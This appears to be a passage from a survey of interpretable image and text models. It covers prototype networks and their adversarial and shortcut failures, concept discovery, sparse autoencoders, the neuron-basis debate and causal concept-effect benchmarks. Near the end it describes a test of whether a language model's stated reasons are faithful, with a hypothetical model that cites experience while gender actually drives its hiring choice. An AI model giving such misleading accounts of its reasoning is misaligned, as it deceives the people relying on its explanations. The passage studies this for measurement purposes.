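A convolutional network first turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid, in which each cell holds a list of 128 to 512 activations. A prototype is one such list. Each of the 200 species in CUB has ten prototypes, so there are 2,000 in total. For each prototype $p_j$, the network measures the distance to all 49 cells $z$ and keeps the best match:

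$$g_j(x) = \max_z \log \frac{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + 1}{\lVert z - p_j \rVert^2 + \epsilon}$$

The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, an exact match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.01 scores 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The last layer computes each species' logit as a weighted sum of the 2,000 similarity scores.

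Training has three stages:

1. The convolutional layers and the prototypes learn together, while the last layer's weights stay fixed at 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between it and every other species. Besides the classification error, training reduces the distance from each image to the nearest prototype of its species, and increases the distance to the prototypes of other species.
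2. Each prototype moves to the nearest grid cell from any training photograph of its species. From then on it corresponds to a real piece of a photograph, which the user can look at. Chen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, this step changes no confident correct prediction if the prototypes move only a little.
3. Only the last layer's weights change. A penalty pushes the negative ones towards zero, so that the network depends less on arguments of the form "species A, because it does not look like species B".

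One photograph of a clay-coloured sparrow had a similarity of 3.954 to the prototype for that species' head and 1.447 to the prototype for a Brewer's sparrow's head. With the first-stage weights, these two prototypes together add 3.954 − 0.5 × 1.447 = 3.23 to the clay-coloured sparrow's logit and 1.447 − 0.5 × 3.954 = −0.53 to the Brewer's sparrow's. If the third stage moved the negative weights to zero and left the others at 1, the contributions would be 3.95 and 1.45. The other 1,998 prototypes contribute in the same way. The user sees the best matches as pairs of image patches with their scores. For a red-bellied woodpecker, these included the head, at 6.499, and the wing, at 4.392.

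Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with the same networks without a prototype layer, using photographs cropped to the bird:

| Base network | ProtoPNet accuracy (%) | Ordinary network accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

The largest loss in accuracy is 3.5 points, and the two oldest designs improve. This supports Rudin's claim that readable image models need not be much less accurate. The result was weaker on uncropped photographs, where three ProtoPNets reached between 72.7% and 75.7%. Adding their logits raised accuracy to 80.8%, compared with 86.5% for the best of the other published networks, but gave users three times as many prototypes to read.

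Many variants followed. *Decoupling Deep Learning for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2022) describes several, including Gen-ProtoPNet, whose prototypes can cover more than one grid cell, and XProtoNet, whose prototypes vary in position and size.

Unlike a named concept, a prototype is an image patch, and the user has to work out what matters about it. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (2025) accordingly treats concept-based and prototype-based networks as separate families. A match on a bird's head could be due to its colour or its shape, and heat maps have the same ambiguity. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) responded by adding a method that explains the prototypes ProtoPNet has learned.

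### Heads on stomachs and compressed photographs

The weighted sum in ProtoPNet is exactly what the network computes, so Rudin's objection to imitations doesn't apply. But the explanation only works if patches that are close together in the network's activations also look alike to people, and the other way round. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested both directions on CUB, and both failed. (Other researchers later tested prototypes with people.)

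The first experiment used a correctly classified photograph in which a head prototype matched the bird's head. The researchers searched for a tiny change to the pixels, at most 8 steps on a scale of 255, that would raise the prototype's similarity to another part of the picture and lower it at the head. After the change, the network matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach. People could not see the change, and the predicted species stayed correct, so checking only the network's accuracy would not reveal the mismatch.

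To measure how often this works, they tried to move each of the five best-matching prototypes in 200 photographs, and counted a success if at least one moved. The success rate was 99.5% with a ResNet-18 base and 93.0% with a ResNet-34. Training on deliberately altered images reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but it also reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs, from 75.8% to 56.3% with the ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with the ResNet-34.

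An attacker has to design such changes, and ordinary networks are known to be vulnerable to them too. The second experiment is more worrying because it involves no attacker. Hoffmann and colleagues chose half of the 200 species at random and saved their photographs with strong JPEG compression, which leaves faint marks that people barely notice. Similar marks could appear if a hospital collected its images of one disease from a different machine. The researchers trained ProtoPNets on this collection and tested them on photographs with and without the compression.

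| Base network | Accuracy with the same compression (%) | Accuracy on the original photographs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 |

The networks had learned a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in real use, and the explanations didn't reveal it. For a compressed photograph, they showed reasonable matches between parts of birds, but the similarity scores dropped sharply for the same photograph without compression. A user who saw only the explanation for the compressed photograph would think the network had recognised a head or a wing, when part of the match came from the compression.

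This problem is easier to reduce. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed a random half of all the training images, so that compression no longer indicated the species, accuracy on the original photographs was 76.3% to 77.7%, at most about two points below that of the same networks trained on clean photographs. The similarity scores also became more stable, though not completely. But this fix requires someone to know about the shortcut already, and the explanation should have helped reveal it.

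### Highlighted regions and the pixels behind them

ProtoPNet also draws a box around the part of the photograph that matched, by enlarging the 7 × 7 grid to the size of the picture and marking the area with the highest similarity. This assumes that a grid cell describes only the pixels underneath it, but each convolutional layer mixes neighbouring positions, so after many layers a cell over the bird's head may also depend on its tail or the sky.

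Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measured how much this matters. For each CUB test photograph, they found the best-matching prototype and its box, then changed only pixels outside the box to lower the prototype's score. If the box contained everything the match depended on, the score could not change.

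One study tested ProtoPNet and three successors. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree, and ProtoPool lets classes share prototypes. TesNet measures the similarity between a patch and a prototype by projecting the patch onto the prototype's direction, rather than by the distance between them.

| Model | Fall in the prototype's score | Accuracy before and after the change (%) | Fall in score with the remedy | Accuracy before and after, with the remedy (%) |
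|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 76.4, 68.2 | 1.7% | 76.5, 74.0 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 82.5, 70.4 | 1.7% | 82.9, 78.0 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 80.8, 76.0 | 8.4% | 81.2, 77.4 |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 81.6, 75.8 | 0.1% | 82.6, 81.5 |

The box also moved. For ProtoPNet, the new and old boxes had an average intersection over union of 76%. With a VGG-16 base, whose cells depend on a smaller part of the picture, ProtoPNet's score fell by only 7.0%, which supports the explanation that mixing between positions is the cause. TesNet stayed robust when Sacha and colleagues removed its special training terms, so they attribute its advantage to how it measures similarity.

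These are worst cases, because the changes were designed to do damage. They show that pixels outside the box can affect the match, but not how much they affect it in an ordinary photograph.

The remedy in the table has two parts. First, the network processes each training picture a second time with everything outside the matched region blacked out, and is penalized if the similarity map changes. Second, training covers random rectangles in the pictures with noise or grey. The second pass adds about 40% to the training time. The random rectangles alone produced much of the improvement, reducing the fall in ProtoPNet's score to 5.0% and raising its accuracy from 76.4% to 78.6%. For TesNet, the rectangles worked best without the penalty. ProtoPool barely improved with either part.

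### How far the repairs go

The remedy by Sacha and colleagues makes the boxes more trustworthy, but it doesn't bring the network's measure of similarity closer to human judgment. Compression leaves artifacts inside the box as well as outside it, so the reason for a match can still be unclear even when the box is perfectly placed.

ProtoTree replaces the 2,000 scores with a path through a tree, where each branch depends on how strongly one prototype is present. The path is shorter to read, but it can lead to a species because parts were absent, the kind of negative reasoning that Chen and colleagues had tried to reduce. ProtoTree also doesn't fix the problem with the boxes. It lost 12.1 points of accuracy in the test above, the most of the four models, perhaps because one changed match near the top of a tree can change the rest of the path.

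PIP-Net, from 2023, comes closer to answering Hoffmann and colleagues' objection. It trains on two altered copies of the same photograph and learns to assign matching patches to the same prototype, so changes that people would ignore should affect the match less. This training can only cover the kinds of change it uses. Sacha and colleagues mention that PIP-Net can also detect inputs unlike its training data, but they didn't include it in their test.

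Prototypes can also be redundant. According to *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026), they tend to gather on the most informative region, so a species' ten prototypes might all show its head. The explanation would then seem to combine ten pieces of evidence but contain only one. Many earlier methods added penalties to keep prototypes apart. The paper describes these as insufficient and proposes changing the geometry of the activation space instead.

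The most direct response to the problem with the boxes is *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which describes a vision transformer that keeps the parts of an object separate. The paper notes that any network with a linear last layer can present its logit as an exact sum, so exactness alone is weak evidence that the terms mean what they seem to. It therefore tests the parts by swapping them. When a part from a bird of another species replaced the original, the new part indicated its own species in 57 to 80% of cases on the fine-grained datasets and the original bird's species in at most 0.5%. The terms for the other parts changed by at most 0.044. The model's parts also referred to the same region of the bird more consistently than the strongest competitor's, scoring 67.8 against 63.0 on the paper's measure.

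These are the developers' own figures, but the swap test checks that a part's contribution comes from that part, which the boxes in ProtoPNet only suggested. It doesn't check whether the network is detecting something a person would recognise. If all photographs of one species had the same compression marks, a wing cut from one of them would include the marks, and the network could pass the test by detecting those.

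## From 2019: finding concepts that nobody has labelled

ProtoPNet learns its own parts, but only during training. For a network that is already trained, TCAV can test only the concepts a user thinks of. Someone who suspects that a classifier recognises basketball by the ball and the hoop will test those two, and won't find out if the network depends more on the players' jerseys.

### Clusters of image segments

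Ghorbani and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, proposed a method, ACE, that produces the candidate concepts itself. It takes one class at a time and has three steps:

1. ACE cuts photographs of the class into segments, which are patches of similar colour. *ConceptExplainer* (2022), a tool that uses ACE, starts with 50 photographs and cuts each one three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, so that large and small things both get a segment of their own. This gives 7,250 segments.
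2. It enlarges every segment to the size of a full picture, runs it through a network and records the activations at one layer. K-means clustering then sorts the segments into groups with similar activations, and ACE discards those that fit their group badly. Nearly every photograph of a police van contains asphalt, so asphalt forms a group. Grass that appears in only one photograph doesn't.
3. It uses each group as the example pictures for a concept and computes a TCAV score.

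The jerseys did turn out to be the most important concept for basketball. Ghorbani and colleagues also asked 30 people to find the odd one out among six pictures. The participants were right 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts from a hand-labelled collection, so the groups looked coherent to people.

ACE depends on how well it segments images and clusters the segments and, as Ghorbani and colleagues stress, on whether segments with similar activations also look similar to people. It is also poorly suited to concepts that don't occupy their own patch of an image, such as symmetry. Researchers have kept using it on practical problems, as in *Explainability of Deep Learning-Based Plant Disease Classifiers Through Automated Concept Identification* (2024).

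### How much a set of concepts leaves out

ACE returns a list of concepts with scores, but the scores don't show whether the list is long enough to account for the network's predictions. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a measure of this. Let $f$ be the full network and $h$ the part of it above the chosen layer. Each concept in the set $C$ is a direction in that layer, and $v_C(x)$ lists how strongly the activations for input $x$ point along each of them. A small extra network $g$ tries to rebuild the activations from this list alone. Completeness compares the accuracy that remains with the original accuracy:

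$$\eta(C) = \frac{\sup_g \Pr\left[y = \operatorname{argmax}_k h_k(g(v_C(x)))\right] - a_r}{\Pr\left[y = \operatorname{argmax}_k f_k(x)\right] - a_r}$$

Here $y$ is the true label, $a_r$ is the accuracy of guessing, and $\sup_g$ means that $g$ is the best rebuilding network available. Suppose a network for ten equally common classes is 90% accurate with its original activations and 70% accurate with the rebuilt ones. Completeness is then (70 − 10)/(90 − 10) = 0.75. A score of 1 means that the concepts contain enough information for the network to reach its usual accuracy.

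A high score doesn't make the concepts meaningful, because with enough random directions, $g$ could rebuild the activations almost perfectly. Yeh and colleagues therefore search for directions that are complete, distinct from each other, and close to the activations of a group of similar image patches.

They then divide the credit among the concepts with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint payoff. The importance of concept $c_i$, which they call its ConceptSHAP, is the average amount of completeness it adds over all the orders in which someone could add the $m$ concepts:

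$$s_i = \sum_{S \subseteq C \setminus \{c_i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m - |S| - 1)!}{m!}\left[\eta(S \cup \{c_i\}) - \eta(S)\right]$$

For example, "stripes" might have a completeness of 0.60 on its own and "hooves" 0.45, while the two together reach 0.75. Stripes add 0.60 if they come first and 0.75 − 0.45 = 0.30 if they come second, so their share is the average, 0.45. Hooves add 0.45 or 0.15, so their share is 0.30. The two shares sum to 0.75. Removing each concept in turn would have credited stripes with 0.30 and hooves with 0.15, because the remaining concept partly makes up for the loss of the other.

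Like a TCAR score, however, completeness doesn't show that the network uses a concept. A "grass" direction may help $g$ only because grass and zebras appear together.

### From clusters to a dictionary of directions

K-means puts each segment in exactly one group, although a patch of a photograph can easily show two things at once. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, replaced clustering with non-negative matrix factorisation. They cut patches from the pictures of a class and put the activations in a table $A$, with one row per patch, then look for two smaller tables whose product is close to it:

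$$A \approx UV, \qquad U \geq 0,\ V \geq 0$$

Each row of $V$ is the direction for one concept, and each row of $U$ gives the strengths of all the concepts in one patch. Suppose a layer has three activations, "dirt" is the direction (2, 0, 1), and "trousers" is (0, 3, 1). A patch with activations (4, 3, 3) is then two parts dirt and one part trousers. If those two directions were the centres of k-means groups, the patch would be assigned only to "dirt", with a squared error of 17, and the explanation would omit the trousers.

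Because no entry is negative, the method describes a patch by adding concepts together and can't subtract one from another. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that the activations must also be non-negative, which holds for any network that sets negative values to zero.

CRAFT can also split a concept into narrower ones by repeating the factorisation at an earlier layer. It estimates importance by randomly weakening the concepts and measuring how much of the resulting variation in the class score each one causes, and it traces each concept back to the pixels. Fel and colleagues applied it to a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon that a network had classified as a shovel. The two most influential concepts were dirt and ski trousers. People often wear ski trousers when they clear snow, but a TCAV user would be unlikely to think of testing that concept.

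In 2023 Fel and other colleagues pointed out that several of these methods solve the same problem. All of them choose $U$ and $V$ to make $\lVert A - UV \rVert^2$, the total squared error, as small as possible. The rows of $V$ form a dictionary of directions, and the methods differ only in the constraints:

| Method | Constraint |
|---|---|
| K-means clustering, as in ACE | Each row of $U$ contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros |
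| Non-negative factorisation, as in CRAFT | No entry of $U$ or $V$ is negative |
| Sparse autoencoder | A trained network computes $U$ from $A$, and each row of $U$ has few non-zero entries |

A sparse autoencoder usually has many more directions than the layer has activations. For one input, it might use fifty directions out of 100,000. In 2023, researchers began using sparse autoencoders to find thousands of concepts at once in language models. They later built concept bottleneck models from the directions that sparse autoencoders find.

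The shared formula also means that the directions a method finds depend on its constraints, so no method simply reads off the network's "own" concepts. Someone has to check whether the directions are any good.

### Checking what the methods find

Researchers can check a sparse autoencoder by putting its rebuilt activations back into the network and measuring how much worse the network performs. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best sparse autoencoders of the time usually made a language model only about as good as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Papers had made the damage look small by reporting the loss, a measure of prediction error, on a linear scale. Bushnaq argued that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. The researcher Leo Gao mostly agreed, but also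 wanted to measure how well people can explain when each direction becomes active.

Deleting a concept from images tests whether the network relies on it. When Ghorbani and colleagues removed the five most important ACE concepts from photographs, the network misclassified more than 80% of the photographs it had previously classified correctly. Some of these errors may have come from the holes, since the network had never trained on photographs with pieces missing.

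Agreement between runs is a harder test for sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained them on the same layer of the language model Llama 3 8B and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. When each autoencoder had about 131,000 directions, only 30% were shared across seeds. An older design that penalizes large strengths was more stable than the newer one that keeps a fixed number of the strongest directions. Two dictionaries can both be useful and still disagree, for example if one has a direction for "dog" where the other has several for breeds. But a direction that appears in only one run is weak evidence that the network itself treats it as a unit.

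The last check is whether people agree on a name for each concept. None of these methods produces words, so a person or a language model has to look at the strongest examples and describe what they share, and some concepts may have no word. When Ghorbani and colleagues asked people for one word per concept, an average of 56% gave the most common word or a synonym, far below the 99% who could spot the odd one out.

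Names can also be too narrow. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how a direction researchers named "God" might also respond to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to God. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes the opposite error, in which a single description of a neuron with several meanings becomes too general to identify what activates the neuron.

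### Single neurons or learned dictionaries

Network Dissection had labelled individual units, which the language-model literature calls neurons. Researchers moved to dictionaries because many neurons seemed polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network that needs more concepts than it has neurons represents them as overlapping combinations of neurons. A sparse autoencoder might then separate the concepts.

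*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. For example, when Bau and colleagues rotated a layer, they mixed its units without adding any concepts.

In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its best-known examples. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped popularize one of them, a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects V shapes. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, it also responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face. In the original network, almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. After he retrained the network with newer design features, but with the same size and data, he could easily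 interpret 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons.

For language models, Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and called them its two poles. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, he estimated that about 90% of poles had one main function, 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. He acknowledges that these figures depend on how many weak activations he includes and on what he accepts as a single function.

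Hindustan Times also reports that he found one main meaning for about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons in GPT-2 XL, compared with 1.7% of the model's neurons in his 2023 project. The network is the same, so the increase must come from better tools, a different standard for "one meaning", or both. The blogger thezvi likewise warns in *I Can See Everything* against reading the larger jump, from 1.7% to 90%, as a like-for-like improvement.

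Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports more specific tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model that uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token (a word or piece of a word). Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in the selected experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had either a single role or one role that mattered far more than the others. A language model given only a neuron's description could predict with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate it. Another test replaced a neuron's activations with ones that a model had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage caused by switching the neuron off.

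Shone and Dunlap (2026), supported by Anthropic's Fellows programme, took a different approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They examined what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it, and found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active both for a question about a password cracker and for one about a Gospel. In both cases it adds the word "John", for John the Ripper and for John the Evangelist.

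Supporters of dictionaries can reply that this makes the neuron's output readable but not its input, so the neuron still doesn't show whether the model has recognised a password cracker or a Gospel. The V-shape neuron has the same limitation, since it doesn't separate cats from cars. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thinks Cammarata defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*. The 95% figure is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the comparison was with random text. A description such as "religious text" could pass that test even if the neuron responds only to "God".

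Another reply is that even if every neuron has a clear description, a person would have to read far more descriptions to follow a larger model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token when loss is allowed to rise by 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed grew about twentyfold.

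Direct comparisons have given mixed results. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, which weakens one of the main arguments for dictionaries. But Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) found that sparse autoencoders separated concepts better than the models' own neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, but about as good as trained methods at steering a model's behaviour.

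The two approaches can also work together. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) used a form of matrix factorisation to find groups of neurons that act together. The days of the week shared a core set of neurons, and each day also had some of its own. The readable unit for a concept like "Tuesday" would therefore be a combination of neurons, which required a learned dictionary to find.

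## From 2019: measuring the causal effect of a concept

Whether a user proposes a concept or an algorithm finds it, an explanation can give it credit for a prediction that it did not affect. This happens easily when concepts occur together. Suppose a classifier reads restaurant reviews and outputs the probability that a review is positive. It outputs 0.9 when the review praises the food and 0.1 when it criticizes the food, and it ignores comments about the service. Diners who like the food tend to like the service too, so 100 reviews might divide as follows:

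| | Praises the service | Criticizes the service |
|---|---|---|
| Praises the food | 40 reviews, output 0.9 | 10 reviews, output 0.9 |
| Criticizes the food | 10 reviews, output 0.1 | 40 reviews, output 0.1 |
| Average output | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The averages differ by 0.48, but the whole difference comes from the food. If someone rewrote the comments about service in every review and left the rest alone, no output would change. Comparing the averages therefore makes service seem to matter a great deal when it has no effect. This problem is called confounding, and food is the confounder.

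### Switching one concept

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined the effect of a concept as the average change in a classifier's output when the concept alone switches from absent to present:

$$\text{CaCE}(C_0, f) = \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 1)] - \mathbb{E}_g[f(I) \mid do(C_0 = 0)]$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $I$ is an image, and $g$ is the process that produces images from concepts. $do$ means that someone sets the concept to a value, rather than selecting images that already have it. Without the two $do$s, the formula gives the difference between group averages, which Goyal and colleagues call ConExp. In the restaurant example, ConExp is 0.48 and the causal concept effect is 0.

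The measure requires pairs of images that differ in only one concept, and these rarely exist. Goyal and colleagues therefore trained a variational autoencoder, a network that generates images from random numbers, and gave it the class and the concept as extra inputs. They produced each pair by running the network twice on the same random numbers, once with the concept and once without it. The estimate is the average difference in the classifier's output over many pairs.

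To check the estimates, they built datasets in which they could make the switch themselves. In one, the classifier had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and the concept was the bar's colour. In another, it had to tell bathrooms from showers, and the concept was an object pasted into the photograph. They also varied how strongly the concept went with one class:

| Data | Share of each class with the concept | True effect | Generated pairs | ConExp | TCAV score |
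|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60%, 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99%, 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

The TCAV scores don't measure the size of an effect, so they aren't on the same scale as the others, and a score of 1.00 beside a true effect of 0.58 isn't an error. The 0.76 in the first row is a more serious problem, because the network didn't use colour and a user who saw that score would probably conclude that it did.

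The generated pairs did well here, but a second version of the method, which rebuilds an existing picture with the concept switched, estimated the effect of the bars at 0.30 when the true effect was 0.58. The generator also learns from the same biased data as the classifier, so if bicycles usually appear beside cars, it may add a car whenever it adds a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks: switching the class itself should have a large effect, and switching a meaningless random concept should have almost none. They acknowledge that an estimate can pass both checks and still be wrong.

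### A language model that forgets

Counterfactual texts were harder to generate than counterfactual images. Replacing the politician in a news article, for example, would also change the topics and probably the adjectives. *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2020) changed the activations that represent the text instead of the text itself.

They started with BERT, a language model whose activations serve as input to a classifier, and trained a second copy further with this loss:

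$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{control}} - \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{treated}}$$

The first term covers BERT's original tasks, such as predicting hidden words. The second is the error in predicting a control concept, which the copy should retain. The third is the error in predicting the treated concept, which training should remove from the copy. A small classifier is continually trained to detect the treated concept, while the minus sign means the copy is trained to increase the classifier's error.

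To estimate the effect, the method sums the absolute differences between the two BERT versions' predicted class probabilities for each test text, then averages over the texts. If a text gets probabilities of (0.8, 0.2) from one version and (0.6, 0.4) from the other, it contributes 0.4 to the average. The control concept matters because a version that had lost information about both the adjectives and the politician would mix their effects. Feder and colleagues report that iterative nullspace projection (INLP), an earlier method without control concepts, tends to overestimate effects. INLP repeatedly trains linear classifiers to find a concept in the activations and removes the directions they use.

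CausaLM can only estimate what happens when a concept disappears, so it can't compare good food with bad food. It also compares two networks with different training, and some of the difference between them may have nothing to do with the concept.

### CEBaB: restaurant reviews rewritten by people

Researchers had mostly tested such methods on artificial data or on data made for one method. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) introduced a shared test built from 2,299 real restaurant reviews. Paid workers rewrote each review so that it praised, criticized or no longer mentioned one of four aspects (food, service, ambiance or noise), keeping everything else the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five workers then labelled the aspects in each text, and five rated it from one to five stars.

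In 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the aspect had changed as intended. Keeping everything else the same was harder. In one pair, the writer hated the afternoon in the version that should criticize the ambiance, and loved it in the version that should leave ambiance out. The first was rated one star and the second five, but the edit changed much more than the ambiance.

The pairs show directly what a classifier responds to. When the food went from bad to good, human ratings rose by an average of 1.84 stars, and a BERT classifier's predicted ratings rose by 1.90. For service, the figures were 0.98 and 1.42, so the classifier reacted to service more strongly than people did.

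To score an explanation method, Abraham and colleagues first compute the true effect for each pair. If $x^{c}$ is a review and $x^{c'}$ is the version with the aspect changed from $c$ to $c'$, the effect is

$$\widehat{\text{ICaCE}} = \mathcal{N}(x^{c'}) - \mathcal{N}(x^{c})$$

where $\mathcal{N}$ gives the classifier's probability for each star rating. The method has to predict this list of differences from the first review alone. Its error is the average distance between its prediction and the true list, measured in three ways. Cosine distance compares only the directions of the two lists, the norm difference compares only their sizes, and Euclidean distance compares both. Suppose the true change for two classes is (−0.2, 0.2). A prediction of (−0.4, 0.4) has no error in direction but is twice too large, while (0.2, −0.2) has the right size and the opposite direction.

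These are the errors for the BERT classifier with five star ratings, where lower is better:

| Method | How it predicts the change | Direction | Size | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Subtracts two random predictions | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Matching | Finds another review with the desired aspects and subtracts the outputs | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| ConExp | Subtracts group averages | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
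| S-Learner | Fits a logistic regression from the four aspects to the classifier's output | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| TCAV | Uses the sensitivities to the concept's direction | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | Divides credit among the concepts | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| CausaLM | Uses a copy that has forgotten the concept | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| INLP | Removes the concept from the activations | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

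Matching, which Abraham and colleagues had included as a simple baseline, was best on size and nearly tied with INLP on direction. S-Learner was best on the combined measure. Neither matching nor S-Learner uses the classifier's internals. TCAV predicted the direction no better than random guessing.

The comparison slightly favors Matching and S-Learner, which are given the change to predict and use estimated labels for all four aspects. TCAV receives no information about whether the food goes from good to bad or from bad to good, so it could hardly get the direction right. Still, someone may want to know what would happen if the food were worse, and TCAV doesn't answer that question.

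### Language models as editors

Researchers can also use the pairs in CEBaB to train explanation methods. In *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations*, Wu, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) trained a second network to imitate a classifier on both the original texts and approximate counterfactuals, meaning versions with one concept changed.

By 2023 language models could write the counterfactuals themselves. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) prompted one to change a given concept in a text and leave the confounding concepts alone. The explanation is the difference between the classifier's outputs for the original and edited texts. This worked very well on CEBaB, but it requires a language model for every explanation. To avoid this, their second method uses the language model only during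 training, to learn which texts count as similar, and afterwards finds matches among existing texts. It beat many of the simpler methods.

Counterfactuals can also test the reasons a language model gives for its answers. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton et al., 2025) compares two numbers for each concept in a question. The first is the concept's causal effect on the model's answer. The second depends on how often the model cites the concept as an influence when it explains its answers to the original question and to versions with the concept changed. The explanations are faithful to the extent that the two numbers agree across concepts. Suppose a model chooses between two job applicants, and swapping their genders often changes its choice, but it nearly always cites experience in its explanations. The explanations would score badly even if each one sounded reasonable. The test depends on the quality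 of the edited questions, because the measured effect is wrong if an edit changes more than gender.

### Concepts that cannot change alone

All of this assumes that someone can change one concept and keep the others fixed. Goyal and colleagues note that this can fail, for example when two concepts exclude each other. Feder and colleagues had this problem with topics. They measured topics as shares of a text that add up to one, so a review with a smaller share about films must have a larger share about something else. They couldn't write true counterfactuals for topics, so they planned instead to check whether a topic's estimated effect was larger in the kinds of review where the topic was common, a much weaker test.

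Another reply is to let the consequences of a change happen. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, wrote down equations for how concepts influence one another and had GPT-4o turn the resulting values into texts. They made three datasets. One has interviews in which nurses tell a personnel officer about themselves and their jobs, and a model has to predict each nurse's risk of violence at work. The other two have descriptions of symptoms and personal statements from job applicants. In the interviews, a nurse's department depends on gender $G$, race $R$ and a random term $\varepsilon$:

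$$D = \text{round}(0.5G + 0.4R + 0.4 + \varepsilon)$$

with the result kept between 0 and 3. For a man ($G = 1$) with $R = 0$ and $\varepsilon = 0.8$, the sum is 1.7, which rounds to 2, the code for psychiatry. To create the counterfactual, they set $G$ to 0 and keep $\varepsilon$ the same. The sum becomes 1.2, so the nurse now works in intensive care, code 1. GPT-4o then writes the new interview with the same outline and background facts as before. Department is a mediator here, because part of gender's influence passes through it.

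This changes what the effect means. In the restaurant example, slow service might let the food go cold. Worse service would then lead to worse comments about the food, which would lower the classifier's output even though the classifier does not use service. The total effect of service would be negative, but its direct effect, with the food held constant, would be zero. Someone checking whether a hiring system uses gender from an application needs the direct effect. The total effect is more useful for asking how the system's treatment of applicants would change if their gender had been different from the start.

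The total effect also depends on the equations. Toker and colleagues argue that their equations need not match the real world, because the benchmark measures how well a method explains a given model, whatever that model has learned. This is reasonable for comparing methods on the benchmark, but measuring the total effect of gender in a real hiring system still requires knowing what gender influences.

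### Matching wins again

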